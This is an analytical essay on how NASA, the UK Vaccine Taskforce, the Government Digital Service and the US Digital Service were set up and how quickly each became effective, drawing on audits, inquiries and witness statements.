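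NASA's engineers planned the work, ran the competitions and checked the results. Von Braun thought they could do this only if they kept building things themselves. According to *Managing Saturn*, he called this the "dirty hands" philosophy, and his centre kept a distinctive ability to do its own engineering after joining NASA.

This became harder as the contracts multiplied. NASA processed about 44,000 purchasing actions in 1960 and almost 300,000 in 1965, and engineers who had joined to do research spent more and more of their time supervising companies. In 1991 the National Academy of Public Administration surveyed more than 2,000 of NASA's scientists and engineers, and concluded that contracting had weakened the agency's own expertise. It argued that practical work gives engineers a "sixth sense for spotting problems early". Critics replied that NASA's engineers could be expected to favor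 that view. A few weeks earlier, a committee under Norman Augustine, who ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, had concluded that NASA no longer needed to match every contractor's skills and could buy well with fewer people. Augustine's industry would have gained from this, but the country had far more experienced space engineers in 1990 than in 1958. Von Braun's approach was easier to justify in NASA's early years, when much of the hardware was new to the companies too.

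### Early failures and the date of competence

NASA's first space launch, on 11 October 1958, was an air force project it had taken over ten days earlier. The probe, Pioneer 1, was supposed to orbit the Moon, but its rocket malfunctioned and it fell back to Earth. Two more Pioneers failed to reach the Moon that year. Pioneer 4 escaped Earth's gravity in March 1959 but passed about 36,000 miles from the Moon. These failures are weak evidence about the agency's competence, because other organisations had designed the spacecraft and rockets before NASA existed.

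The Ranger probes are a fairer test. NASA had JPL design them to photograph the Moon before crashing into it, and the first six failed between 1961 and 1964. Rocket faults stranded the first two near Earth. The third and fifth missed the Moon, and the fourth hit it after its electronics had stopped working. After the fifth failure, NASA held an inquiry and JPL replaced the project's managers. JPL also added tests and stopped sterilising the spacecraft with heat, which could damage components. Ranger 6 then reached the Moon in February 1964, but its cameras did not work. Ranger 7 sent back thousands of pictures that July, and the last two Rangers also succeeded. JPL had many good engineers when it joined NASA, but they needed more than five years to make a lunar probe work.

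NASA's first useful result came in April 1960, about two years after the founding decision, when it launched TIROS 1, a weather satellite begun by the Defense Department. Forecasters used its pictures of clouds. Mercury, which NASA ran from the start, took longer. One test rocket broke up in July 1960, and another rose a few inches in November and settled back on the launch pad. Alan Shepard made a short flight into space on 5 May 1961, three weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited Earth. Kennedy proposed the Moon landing to Congress on 25 May, which he could hardly have done if Shepard had been killed.

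John Glenn orbited Earth on 20 February 1962, and two more astronauts did so that year. NASA therefore seems to have become dependable at human spaceflight in 1962, about four years after the decision to found it. Its lunar probes became dependable in 1964 or 1965.

The air force's estimates give no reason to think that creating a civilian agency delayed putting an American in orbit, unless Eisenhower would have given the military considerably more money than the Defense Department's research agency was willing to allow. In July 1958 the air force offered to put a person in orbit by June 1960 for $106.6 million. The research agency would allow at most $50 million for the first year, and the air force estimated that this would delay the flight until late 1961 or early 1962, the same period in which Glenn flew for NASA. The air force was asking for money and may have been too optimistic about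 both dates.

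## Buying before the science is settled: the UK Vaccine Taskforce, 2020

A new vaccine typically takes at least ten years to develop. In spring 2020 the British government wanted one against Covid-19 within 12 to 18 months. It could do little to speed up the research, which universities and drug companies in several countries were carrying out. But it could save time afterwards by ordering doses and paying for factories while the trials were still running. Paying for production or capacity before knowing whether the product works is called at-risk funding.

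### A team outside the health department

The government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, had been discussing vaccines with research funders since January 2020. He had worked in the drug industry and took an early interest in messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus. Minutes of a January meeting described mRNA as the quickest option, but unproven and not an area of British strength.

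Until March the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) was in charge of vaccine development. Jones (2024), in *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones*, recalls that Vallance thought the department was too busy with the rest of the pandemic to give vaccines enough attention. The government mainly has to buy and distribute existing vaccines, but Covid-19 also required research, trials and new manufacturing. On 24 March Vallance wrote to Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, that "It can't all just sit in DHSC". Cummings agreed. By 25 March the head of the civil service had decided that the business department, which had closer links with drug companies, should lead the work. That decision founded the taskforce, although ministers did not announce it until 17 April.

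Jones, a director in the business department, led the first team. According to *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (Bingham, 2024), these officials knew little about the drug industry or recent advances in vaccines, and had no close relationships with the companies. Vallance set up an advisory board of outside experts to help them, but it met only every two weeks. The officials had also asked a management consultancy to survey the world's vaccines and recommend which to buy. The consultancy had no specialist knowledge of vaccines either, so the government risked paying for advice that none of its staff could check.

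Bingham had an interest in stressing how much needed fixing, but Jones agrees that the team needed more leadership and more in-house experts. In late April Bingham, by then on the advisory board, also warned that universities were negotiating with manufacturers on their own, without professional help. Vallance worried that some universities might choose partners abroad, whose governments could ban exports.

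### What changed under Kate Bingham

Kate Bingham was a venture capitalist who had invested in new drugs for about 30 years. On 5 May the health secretary, Matt Hancock, asked her on behalf of the prime minister, Boris Johnson, to chair the taskforce. Her conditions for accepting included a direct reporting line to Johnson, rapid decisions, a dedicated budget and a term of only six months. The appointment took effect on 16 May. It was unpaid, and there was no open competition for it.

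Johnson wanted the taskforce to secure vaccines for Britain, help distribute them fairly around the world and prepare the country for future pandemics. He also hoped the first successful vaccine would have "a British flag on it". Bingham replied that she would look for one that was safe and effective, wherever it came from.

Kate Bingham, the taskforce's chair, took the survey of vaccines away from a consultancy and gave it to a team under her deputy, Clive Dix, who had run two biotechnology companies she had backed. One member of the team had managed clinical development for the vaccine businesses of Novartis and GlaxoSmithKline. Ian McCubbin, who had spent a long career making medicines, took charge of manufacturing. On the government side, Nick Elliott came from the Ministry of Defence as director general and made sure the deals followed the rules. Madelaine McTernan, from the government's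 investment body, negotiated the contracts. These leaders and six others formed a steering group that met for two hours on three mornings a week.

By December 2020 the taskforce had about 202 full-time posts, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). People from outside the civil service filled about 80 of them, after checks for conflicts of interest. Industry advisers suggested some of these recruits, as academics had suggested codebreakers to Bletchley Park. Civil servants filled the other three-fifths of the posts and did most of the work of turning experts' recommendations into lawful contracts.

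The chain of command was unusual. Bingham set the strategy and answered to Johnson, not to either department. Elliott was formally responsible for the taskforce's performance and reported to the business department's most senior official. The government settled the details of his responsibilities only in November, when most of the contracts were already in place. Jones insists that the taskforce was never independent of government, because it reported to ministers and needed their approval for its larger contracts. Bingham recalls having little contact with Johnson, so the reporting line probably mattered more for its effect on other departments, as Vannevar Bush's access to Roosevelt had in 1940.

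### From 190 candidates to five contracts

In April 2020 officials counted about 190 vaccines in development around the world. They first dropped any that could not start clinical trials that year, which left about 50. They then considered what kind of immune response each was likely to produce and whether the company could deliver what it promised. This reduced the list to 23, and the taskforce gave priority to detailed checks on 12 of them. It opened commercial negotiations with six companies and kept talking to others. (Bingham gives slightly different figures for some stages, with 30 candidates before the 23 and 15 after.)

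Dix's team asked whether each vaccine was likely to be safe, whether it would protect the people most at risk and win approval, and whether the company could make it quickly in large quantities. Price was not a deciding factor.

The main problem with Moderna, an American company with an mRNA vaccine, was manufacturing. When Bingham arrived, some people in government expected to place a large order with the company, which had offered Britain early doses if it paid in full in advance. Dix's team thought that American customers would come first, and found Moderna reluctant to answer detailed questions about the Swiss factory that would supply Britain. The taskforce turned down a contract worth several hundred million dollars and ordered 7 million doses. Dix predicted that Moderna would deliver no meaningful supply before mid-2021, and Bingham writes that he was right. Because the vaccine worked,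 a buyer who assessed only the science would have missed the supply problem.

The other leading mRNA vaccine came from the German company BioNTech and its American partner Pfizer. In July, just before Britain signed non-binding terms with them, the companies warned that the American government planned to requisition all the available doses. To secure its place, Britain had to agree within 24 hours on wording to protect the companies against legal claims. Officials met the deadline because they had already estimated the possible cost and prepared ministers for the decision, and Britain became the first country to sign terms with the companies.

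By 8 December the taskforce had contracts for five vaccines and outline agreements for two more. The vaccines used four technologies. A viral vector vaccine uses a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions into cells, a protein vaccine contains a piece of the disease-causing virus, and a whole-virus vaccine contains all of that virus, inactivated.

| Developer | Technology | Doses | Agreement |
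|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford | Viral vector | 100 million | Contract, August 2020 |
| Valneva | Whole virus | 60 million | Contract, September 2020 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | 40 million | Contract, October 2020 |
| Novavax | Protein | 60 million | Contract, October 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 7 million | Contract, November 2020 |
| Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline | Protein | 60 million | Non-binding, July 2020 |
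| Janssen | Viral vector | 30 million | Non-binding, August 2020 |

The five contracts covered 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. The taskforce was planning for about 30 million people at high risk, and most of the vaccines required two doses, so a single order of 60 million doses was enough for the whole group. The taskforce placed several orders of at least that size because it expected some of the vaccines to fail.

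The government agreed to pay £914 million of the £2.9 billion before the regulator had approved any vaccine. The companies used this money to start production and support trials. If a vaccine was approved, the payment would count towards the price. If it failed, one contract gave the government a full refund, two a partial refund and two no refund.

Companies could demand such terms because nearly every government wanted their product. The business department had expected to spend about £294 million on each vaccine, but the five contracts averaged about £580 million. Four set no limit on what the government might have to pay if people harmed by a vaccine won claims. None gave Britain rights to the underlying inventions. In return, four contracts gave Britain some form of priority when supplies were short. The taskforce also tried to make up for being a smaller customer than the United States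 or the European Union by helping companies run trials and expand production.

### How a portfolio improves the odds

On 3 April 2020 Bingham asked the experts on the advisory board how likely a Covid-19 vaccine was to succeed. They put the chance at 15% for a vaccine already in clinical trials and at 10% or less for one that was not. At those odds, a government that bought only one vaccine would probably end up without one that worked.

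Suppose, as a round figure, that each of the seven vaccines had a 20% chance of success. Suppose also that the chances were independent, so that the failure of one vaccine would not make the failure of another any more likely. Each vaccine would fail with probability 0.8, and all seven would fail with probability 0.8^7, or about 0.21. The chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.8^7 ≈ 0.79, or 79%

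If each vaccine had a 15% chance of success, the experts' figure, the chance that at least one of the seven would succeed would be 68%. At 10%, it would be 52%. Each extra vaccine adds less than the one before. On the 20% assumption, going from one vaccine to seven raises the chance of at least one success by 59 percentage points, and going from seven to twelve, the number in the original plan, adds another 14.

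The vaccines' chances of success were not independent, because some of them shared a technology. In May 2020 no regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine for any disease. If the mRNA approach itself was flawed, Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines would both fail.

To see how much this matters, suppose that each technology has a 40% chance of working against the virus. If it works, each vaccine that uses it has a 50% chance of success. If it does not, they all fail. Each vaccine still has a 20% chance overall (0.4 × 0.5). But two vaccines with the same technology now both fail with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5^2 = 0.70, compared with 0.64 if they were independent. The taskforce had three such pairs and one vaccine with a technology of its own, so the chance of at least one success would be:

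1 − 0.7^3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.73, or 73%

If all seven vaccines had used the same technology, the chance would have been just under 40%, and buying more vaccines of that type could never have raised it above 40%. This is a good reason to choose promising vaccines of each type, as Bingham and Dix did.

The vaccines also shared a risk that no choice of technology could remove, since nobody had developed a successful vaccine against a human coronavirus. British regulators had approved four of the seven by October 2021. If each had had an independent 20% chance of success, four or more would have succeeded only about 3% of the time. Either the experts were too pessimistic, or the vaccines succeeded for a common reason, perhaps because this virus was an easier target than anyone could have known. The success of the portfolio is therefore weak evidence that the taskforce was unusually good at choosing. Its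 decision about Moderna is better evidence, because Dix's team made a specific prediction about delivery that proved correct.

### Faster approval with the same paperwork

The taskforce still had to write a full business case for each investment, often more than 100 pages long, covering strategy, economics, commercial terms and management. Bingham complained that the standard template had no section on the science. The economic estimates were also of limited use because officials put the possible benefits of the whole programme at anywhere between £11 billion and £231 billion.

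The government saved time by changing who approved the business cases. In September 2020 the Treasury raised the business department's delegated spending limit, the most it could commit to one investment without Treasury approval, from £70 million to £150 million. A panel of senior officials, including some from the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, considered proposals up to that amount.

The vaccine contracts were all above the new spending limit. They went first to the department's existing investment committee, which cut its review time for taskforce proposals from four weeks to between seven and nine days, and then to a new panel of four ministers from the business department, the health department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. By 8 December the ministers had met six times and approved every vaccine contract, while the officials' panel had met three times and considered proposals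 worth £165 million. The higher spending limit applied to only a small part of the money and came after the AstraZeneca contract, so the faster committee and the joint meetings of ministers probably did more to speed up the purchases.

The taskforce also worked on several steps at once. Elliott's staff wrote the business case while other members were still negotiating. The taskforce used non-binding terms to settle the price, quantity and delivery dates before final approval, somewhat as OSRD had used letters of intent to let contractors start work before signing contracts.

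The Treasury was slower to approve the overall budget. The taskforce asked for about £5.2 billion in June. Jones dates the approval to June or July, but Bingham and the National Audit Office date it to September. Bingham thought this was too slow, but concedes that the wait did not delay the work because the binding commitments came later.

### The auditors' criticisms

The National Audit Office began its investigation in August 2020, when the taskforce was signing its first contract. It found several weaknesses in how the government had organised the work, but did not judge whether the vaccines were good value.

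The taskforce had not scored the vaccines on a common numerical scale, which made it harder to see why it had preferred one to another. Officials replied that ministers had to take each decision as information arrived, and could not compare different types of vaccine in real time. This is a fair defence of buying in stages, since Britain could have lost its place in the queue by waiting for complete data on every vaccine. But the taskforce could have scored each vaccine when it finished checking it, which would have left Parliament a clearer record without delaying anything.

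The auditors also found that the organisations with the most experience of vaccinating people had no regular senior representative on the taskforce's programme board until September. Public Health England, which stored and distributed vaccines, had complained about this after changes to the taskforce in June, but the National Health Service (NHS) in England said the taskforce had consulted it regularly. By August these two bodies and the health department had each set up a separate board to plan the vaccinations. Bingham thought it odd that the Cabinet Office wanted her senior staff at meetings about the rollout before they had chosen any vaccines.

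The choice of vaccine did affect the rollout. Pfizer's had to stay below −60°C and came in packs of 975 doses, which was awkward for small clinics and care homes. In November the taskforce rehearsed the deliveries with pizza boxes the size of Pfizer's containers, and vaccinations began six days after the regulator approved the vaccine. Involving the delivery bodies late therefore doesn't seem to have delayed the start, although it led to duplicated planning over the summer.

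Manufacturing went less well. In May 2020 the government announced £93 million to expand a planned vaccine factory and open it in summer 2021, a year early. By August officials expected it to be fully working only in the first quarter of 2022, two or three months ahead of the original date. The government also announced £38 million for a temporary facility to produce doses from August to December 2020, but then decided it did not need the facility and spent £9 million of the money on training and equipment instead. Officials said their plans had changed as they learned what each vaccine required. Early forecasts of 30 million AstraZeneca doses by September 2020 relied on small laboratory batches, and the yields in larger batches were much lower.

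In January 2021 Bingham wrote to the head of the National Audit Office that its investigation was "poorly conceived in its outline and inadequate in its execution". She argued that the auditors lacked specialist knowledge and had distracted her team at a crucial time. The investigation no doubt burdened a team that was still negotiating contracts. But Bingham was defending her own work, and the two favourable reviews she cites by Richard Sykes, a former head of GlaxoSmithKline, were a poor substitute for an audit. She had asked him for the first one herself, to protect the taskforce from criticism within government.

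### Results and the inquiry's verdict

The taskforce produced its first useful result in July 2020, about four months after the decision to found it, when ministers acted on its advice and agreed terms with Pfizer. The regulator approved Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, and the NHS gave the first doses on 8 December. The taskforce seems to have performed dependably from spring 2021, about a year after the founding decision. By mid-April, the NHS in England had met its target of offering a first dose to all nine priority groups, which required a steady supply.

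By the end of October 2021, companies had delivered 145.9 million doses, according to the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022). The taskforce had spent £2.9 billion on vaccines, and the average price across all its agreements was £15.02 a dose. The agreements covered slightly fewer doses than in December 2020, but their total cost had risen from £3.7 billion to £5.8 billion because more of the doses were of the expensive types. Government health officials estimated that vaccination might have prevented up to 128,000 deaths by the end of September.

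The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its report on vaccines and treatments (Module 4) in April 2026. *Module 4 Chair's Statement* describes the development and distribution of vaccines as one of the success stories of the pandemic. In it, Hallett praises the taskforce's "excellent work" and the government's willingness to pay for vaccines at risk. She wants future pandemic plans to include both at-risk funding and the rapid creation of specialist taskforces. She also recommends a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee the country's readiness, so that the government would already have advisers when a pandemic started. One closing submission from outside government to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) called the taskforce's leaders a "gold standard of independence and impact", but criticised the separate programme for treatments as slower and more bureaucratic.

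The taskforce's effect is harder to judge. Without it, Britain would still have bought vaccines, perhaps through the European Union's joint scheme. Bingham's team advised against joining because Britain would have had no say in which vaccines to buy and would have had to give up its talks with AstraZeneca. Britain then started vaccinating before any EU country. The regulator deserves much of the credit for this, but its approval would have been of little use without doses.

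### The debt to earlier research

The first reason Hallett gives for the success is decades of research around the world, including work on mRNA vaccines often intended for cancer. Researchers had also developed methods for making vaccines against SARS and MERS, two related coronavirus diseases, and could adapt these methods to the new virus.

The taskforce had vaccines to choose from because their developers had started work before it was set up. The Oxford team began in January 2020 and had a design in just over two weeks. Moderna designed its vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and made the first batch for trials 25 days later, but the company was already almost ten years old and had raised more than $3 billion. Pfizer and BioNTech had been working together on flu vaccines since 2018. Even the taskforce's largest order, for 100 million Oxford doses,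 had been agreed in outline in April, before Kate Bingham arrived as chair.

All four vaccines Britain had approved by October 2021 used mRNA or viral vectors. The three orders for older types of vaccine had not yet produced one the NHS could use. If the newer technologies had not been ready, a taskforce with the same people and money would have had nothing from this portfolio for at least the first ten months of 2021 and would have needed to look elsewhere, perhaps to the Chinese vaccines on its original list. But other rich countries could buy the same vaccines, so earlier research does not explain why Britain was the first to sign terms with Pfizer.

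## Small technology teams inside government: the Government Digital Service and the US Digital Service

The Government Digital Service (GDS) and the US Digital Service (USDS) had to improve computer systems that belonged to other departments, which had their own staff, suppliers and priorities. The Vaccine Taskforce, by contrast, had its own budget and one kind of product to buy. Both digital teams hired experts from technology companies, but they influenced departments differently. British departments needed central approval to spend money on technology, while USDS mostly relied on agencies wanting its help.

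### From a letter to a working website

In 2010 the British government ran hundreds of websites, many of which duplicated one another. Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, asked the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox to review Directgov, the main site for the public. *Directgov 2010 and beyond* (Lane Fox, 2010) gave the example of students who applied for a loan online and then had to print and sign a 30-page document. Lane Fox estimated that moving 30% of the public's contacts with government online would save more than £1.3 billion a year, before costs.

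Lane Fox wanted a single government website run by a new central team. The team's chief executive would have "absolute authority" over how people experienced every online service, and the power to direct all government spending on those services. On 23 November 2010 Maude replied that he was inclined to accept all her proposals (Maude 2010, *Francis Maude's reply to Martha Lane Fox's letter*). He still had to consult colleagues, but he ordered officials to start recruiting, so 23 November is the best date for the founding decision.

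A small group began work on a trial website in early 2011, spending two weeks in February recruiting people and listing what the public needed from government, according to the Government Digital Service's *Agile does work in government* (2011). They then worked in twelve one-week stages, showing colleagues the results each week. This is a form of agile development, in which programmers build a system in small pieces and change the plan as users react. The first plan was far too ambitious, so after a few weeks the team cut it to the 100 most common needs.

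The trial site cost £261,000 and opened in May, one day late. It attracted more than 100,000 visits in two months. The Government Digital Service's *Alpha.gov.uk wrap-up* (2011) lists the faults users found, including poor accessibility and no way to browse by subject, because the team had run out of time to build the browsing pages. The team recognised that the site's visitors were younger and keener on technology than the general public, and tested the site separately with a more representative group.

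The trial site was only a demonstration. GDS's first live product was a website for petitions to the government, which a team built in eight weeks and opened on 29 July 2011, eight months after Maude's reply. This seems the best candidate for a first useful result. By the time it opened, Mike Bracken, who had run digital development at the *Guardian* newspaper, had arrived as director.

GOV.UK replaced Directgov and Business Link, the government's site for companies, on 17 October 2012. *A GDS Story 2012*, published by the Government Digital Service (GDS), reports 1.1 million visits on the site's first full day. GDS could therefore reliably publish government information about 23 months after the decision to found it. Moving every department and agency to the new site took until December 2014, some months later than planned.

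GDS absorbed Directgov, whose staff had already spent years closing and merging websites, and several smaller teams. Bracken was responsible for more than 100 people when he arrived, most of whom later had to reapply for their jobs. The Government Digital Service's *A GDS Story 2010* quotes Sarah Richards, who worked at Directgov before leading content design for GOV.UK, as certain that GOV.UK could not have appeared so quickly without Directgov.

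### The power to say no

GDS's power over the large computer contracts on which departments spent most of their technology budgets came from spending controls, not from having built a good website. The new government froze technology projects worth more than £1 million in May 2010 and made central approval permanent in March 2011. The Cabinet Office announced the permanent controls jointly with the Treasury in *New government spending controls to deliver billions more in savings* (2011).

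The rules were strictest for anything the public would use. By 2017 a department needed approval for any new website, app or online transaction, whatever it cost. Other digital spending needed approval above £100,000, and technology in general above £5 million. Departments sent GDS about 500 requests a year, explaining how each proposal met GDS's standards. A team of eight reviewed them, and the minister made the final decision on technology costing more than £5 million.

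Maude also set four "red lines" for contracts. No technology contract could cost more than £100 million over its lifetime, and departments could not simply extend an old one. A company that coordinated a department's systems could not also supply services to that department, and contracts for hosting data could last no more than two years. These rules were meant to break up the very large contracts that had left departments dependent on a few companies.

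GDS published standards setting out what it expected of departments. From April 2014 its assessors examined each large online service at three stages of development, and the service had to pass before it could go fully live on GOV.UK. Departments passed 66% of the 283 assessments carried out by December 2016, and the failures suggest that the assessments were more than a formality.

Maude's *Review of the cross-cutting functions and the operation of spend controls* (2021) argues that departments are more likely to take expert advice from the centre when the centre can also stop them doing the wrong thing. The spend controls thus gave the government some of the in-house competence that the Bell Report had called for. But GDS only exercised this authority, which belonged to the minister.

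Maude stayed in the job for five years, which was unusual, and resisted several attempts to move him. In the Institute for Government's *Ministers reflect Lord Maude* (2016), he recalls that departments' technology chiefs initially dismissed GDS as people who only worked on how websites looked. One of them told Bracken, "You're just tinsel". Maude thought their dismissiveness had helped, because they would have resisted much harder if they had known GDS would eventually replace them.

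### How much the controls saved

GDS reported that the spending controls saved £1.3 billion in five years. The figures below come from the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017).

| Financial year | GDS budget | GDS staff | Reported savings from spending controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | £19.8 million | 173 | £145 million |
| 2012–13 | £36.9 million | 228 | £290 million |
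| 2013–14 | £61.4 million | 345 | £91 million |
| 2014–15 | £90.8 million | 493 | £391 million |
| 2015–16 | £96.2 million | 653 | £339 million |

The savings are less certain than the budgets. Government auditors had only moderate confidence in the savings estimates for 2015–16 because they came from forecasts in business cases, and nobody would know the true reduction until each project ended. The estimates also depend on what departments would have spent without the controls, which nobody can observe. In 2013, the National Audit Office judged that only 41% of the savings from the controls were likely to recur every year.

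Auditors confirmed many of the early savings claims. The Cabinet Office reported £354 million of technology savings for 2011–12 from the controls and two other programmes, and £316 million of this met the audit office's criteria, according to Civil Service World's *NAO queries IT savings data* (2013). The auditors could not verify another £348 million that the Cabinet Office said it had saved by negotiating with large suppliers as a single customer. Public Digital's later *Becoming the world's leading digital government* credits GDS with saving over £4 billion in its first four years. Former GDS leaders founded Public Digital, and its figure is about twice the £1.9 billion that GDS itself reported saving over five years through the controls and its other work.

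In 2015–16, the reviewers spent 47% of their time on requests for less than £1 million, which produced only 1% of the savings. Many large projects reached GDS too late for it to change much. In 2016–17, 40% of those at the full business case stage had never come to it before. The controls also did little to move work to smaller suppliers. Large companies still received 94% of the government's spending on digital and technology suppliers in 2015–16, less than one percentage point below their share three years earlier.

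### Twenty-five services

GDS next set out to change the services themselves. In 2012 it chose 25 heavily used ones, known as exemplars, and gave departments until March 2015 to rebuild them with its help. They included registering to vote and applying for Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone with a disability. More than half the applications for each of these were soon arriving online.

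By the deadline, 15 of the 25 services were live and five more were open to the public as trials. GDS also compared each service's expected costs and benefits over ten years. Expected benefits exceeded costs for 12 services and fell short for ten, and departments supplied no data for the other three. Computer Weekly's *Can GDS avoid becoming just another Whitehall silo* reports that the Cabinet Office refused a journalist's request for this review. The results therefore became public only in 2017, through the auditors.

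The online forms were generally better than the old ones, but departments often handled them much as before. In nearly two-thirds of the services, the new form did not lead the department to reorganise its older systems or make them more efficient. Only eight of the 20 available services worked as an integrated whole.

The digital service for paying farm subsidies worked so badly that farmers went back to paper forms in 2015. The National Audit Office found that GDS, the environment department and the agency making the payments had conflicting aims and struggled to work together. GDS's power to refuse money for a poor system did not allow it to reorganise a department that had to pay thousands of farmers on time.

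### Verify

Verify was the largest test of whether GDS could run a shared service that departments depended on. It started in 2011 to let people prove their identity online and use many services with one account. The government did not want to build a single database of citizens, so it paid private companies to check people's identities. A person chose a company, answered its questions and returned to the government service. The department then had to match that person to its own records.

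The system had trouble at both of the last two steps. Some people lacked the online evidence that the companies needed. Others proved their identity but could not get into a service because the department stored their details in a different form. GDS had not fully analysed how departments identified people or kept their records before it designed the system. It also did not track how many verified people reached the service they wanted.

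| Measure | Forecast or target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million by February 2019 |
| Government services connected | 46 by March 2018 | 19 by early 2019 |
| Applicants whose identity a company confirmed | 90% | 48% in February 2019 |
| Estimated benefits, 2016–17 to 2019–20 | £873 million | cut to £217 million |

These figures come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify*, which puts the cost at at least £154 million by December 2018. Even the lower estimate of benefits is doubtful because the auditors could not reproduce it, according to Computer Weekly's *GDS cut expected benefits of troubled Gov.uk Verify system by 75%*. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government flagship digital identification system failing its users* concludes that Verify missed all its original performance targets.

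Departments had little reason to persevere with Verify. They paid a fee each time someone used it, had to write software to match records, and helped people who got stuck. GDS gave up trying to make all departments use it, and most of the connected services kept another way to log in. But departments could not easily abandon it. Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit, relied on Verify, although only 38% of claimants could prove their identity with it. More than 20 reviews examined the programme, and in July 2018 one recommended closing it as soon as practicable.

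Maude still defended the system in 2021, listing it among the shared tools that helped departments create services quickly during the pandemic. It may well have been useful then, but GDS had forecast 25 million users for a different purpose.

### A bigger budget and a weaker mandate

Maude left the Cabinet Office in May 2015 and Bracken left GDS in September. In November the government gave GDS £455 million for the next four years, much more than it had spent before. But the spending controls were already loosening. The Register's *UK.gov depts in post-Mad Frankie Maude landgrab over IT spending controls* (2016) reports that the welfare department alone won approval for £200 million of exceptions in the last quarter of 2015, twice as much as a year earlier. Ministers also disbanded the cabinet committee that had backed the central teams.

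At the same time, GDS was becoming less certain of its role. Its standards were broad principles, and departments complained that they could not predict how assessors would apply them. Advice on linking computer systems was scattered across at least 11 blog posts. One person advised all departments on the security of digital services. In early 2016, temporary staff made up 41% of its workforce.

Maude blames the decline mainly on the weaker mandate, though he is judging arrangements he created. *Dynamic capabilities in the public sector*, a working paper based on interviews with current and former GDS staff, argues that GDS's success eventually weakened it, because departments learned its skills and needed it less. Both explanations are plausible, but neither accounts for Verify, which was in trouble while GDS still had its powers and before most departments had caught up.

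### Rescuing HealthCare.gov

Jennifer Pahlka, who founded a charity that lent programmers to American cities, visited GDS in November 2012. She joined the White House the following year and argued for a similar unit there. The Centre for Public Impact describes the US Digital Service as explicitly modelled on GDS, but it took a very public failure to get the American service started.

HealthCare.gov opened on 1 October 2013 to let people in 36 states compare and buy health insurance, but only six people enrolled on the first day. The site had to check each applicant's identity, income and citizenship against records held by several federal agencies. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the health department, had hired many companies to build it and tried to coordinate them itself.

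The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in July 2014 that CMS had ordered work before it knew what it needed. The cost of the main system rose from $56 million to more than $209 million in under two and a half years. CMS also had too few people who could direct its contractors. Staff were unclear about who could give the contractors instructions, and people without the authority approved more than $30 million of work.

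During the first two weeks, officials mostly blamed heavy traffic, and the contractors added computing capacity. In the third week Todd Park, the president's chief technology officer, brought in a few outside engineers, including Mikey Dickerson, who kept large websites running at Google. According to Steven Brill's 2014 account in *Time*, they were surprised that nobody had a shared display showing which parts of the site were failing, so they set one up. They also began storing frequently requested data where the site could find it quickly, which cut page load times from about eight seconds to two.

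The White House put Jeffrey Zients, a former budget official, in charge of the repairs on 22 October. Three days later he chose one of the contractors, QSSI, to coordinate the others, and promised that the site would work for most people by the end of November. Dickerson ran two meetings a day for engineers from all the companies. He wanted the people who knew most about a problem to speak, whatever their rank, and kept the discussion to faults likely to cause trouble in the next day or two.

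During November the engineers fixed more than 400 faults and installed better hardware. According to the health department's progress report of 1 December, the site was available about 95% of the time, up from about 43% at the start of November. Fewer than 27,000 people enrolled through the site in its first month. More than 975,000 did so between 1 and 24 December, although many were rushing to get insurance that began in January.

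The repair took about six weeks from the engineers' arrival. That was very quick, but they were fixing an existing system, and the contractors' own programmers did most of the work. As with the British exemplars, the public website came first, and the parts the public could not see were less advanced. A senior CMS official told Congress on 19 November that 30 to 40% of the systems still had to be built, including the one for paying insurers.

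### Tours of duty and fees

President Obama founded the US Digital Service, led by Dickerson, on 11 August 2014. It belonged to the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that oversees federal spending, and sent small teams to work inside agencies. On its first day it published a guide with 13 recommendations, such as finding out what people need and putting one person in charge.

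USDS could hire faster than most of the government. Federal agencies normally have to fill permanent posts through a formal competition, in which personnel staff with little technical knowledge often screen the applicants first. USDS used an exception called Schedule A, which let it choose digital experts without that competition, and it had experienced engineers assess the candidates. Recruits usually signed up for no more than two years and could stay for at most four.

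USDS called these appointments tours of duty, as in the armed forces. They suited people who would give up a company salary for a while but did not want a government career. Maude believes that leading specialists will accept less pay for the chance to change something important, and USDS's recruitment somewhat supports his view. But someone who had spent a year learning an agency's old systems would soon leave, and the agency's permanent staff had to carry on the work.

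Its sister unit, 18F, started in March 2014 at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's property and purchasing. 18F was named after the GSA's address at 18th and F Streets in Washington. It also hired people for limited terms, but it charged agencies for their time and was supposed to cover its costs from these fees.

Charging fees gave 18F a reason to do work that agencies valued, but it also left little money for work that no agency was paying for. GSA's inspector general reported in October 2016 that 18F had lost about $31.7 million since it opened. Its staff had spent over half their time on work they could not bill, including developing the organisation and its tools. An agency with a failing project might also be the least likely to set money aside for outside help.

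GAO examined 18F and USDS in August 2016. It counted 32 projects at 18 agencies for 18F and 13 projects at 11 agencies for USDS, in roughly their first year of work. The managers of these projects were generally satisfied, but most had chosen to work with the teams, and satisfaction is weaker evidence than lower costs or shorter waits. GAO found that neither unit had proper performance measures for all its goals. It also warned that some agencies had not settled how their digital teams should work with their chief information officers, who were legally responsible for technology. A further audit in December 2021 found that USDS and 18F did not consistently coordinate the guidance they wrote for agencies.

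### Control over money and invited expertise

The British spending controls applied even to departments that did not want advice. If GDS had waited for invitations, it would probably never have seen many of the contracts it changed or stopped. USDS had White House support, which could get it into agencies in an emergency, but it had no general veto over their spending. If an agency lost interest, the team could do little except appeal to someone senior or leave.

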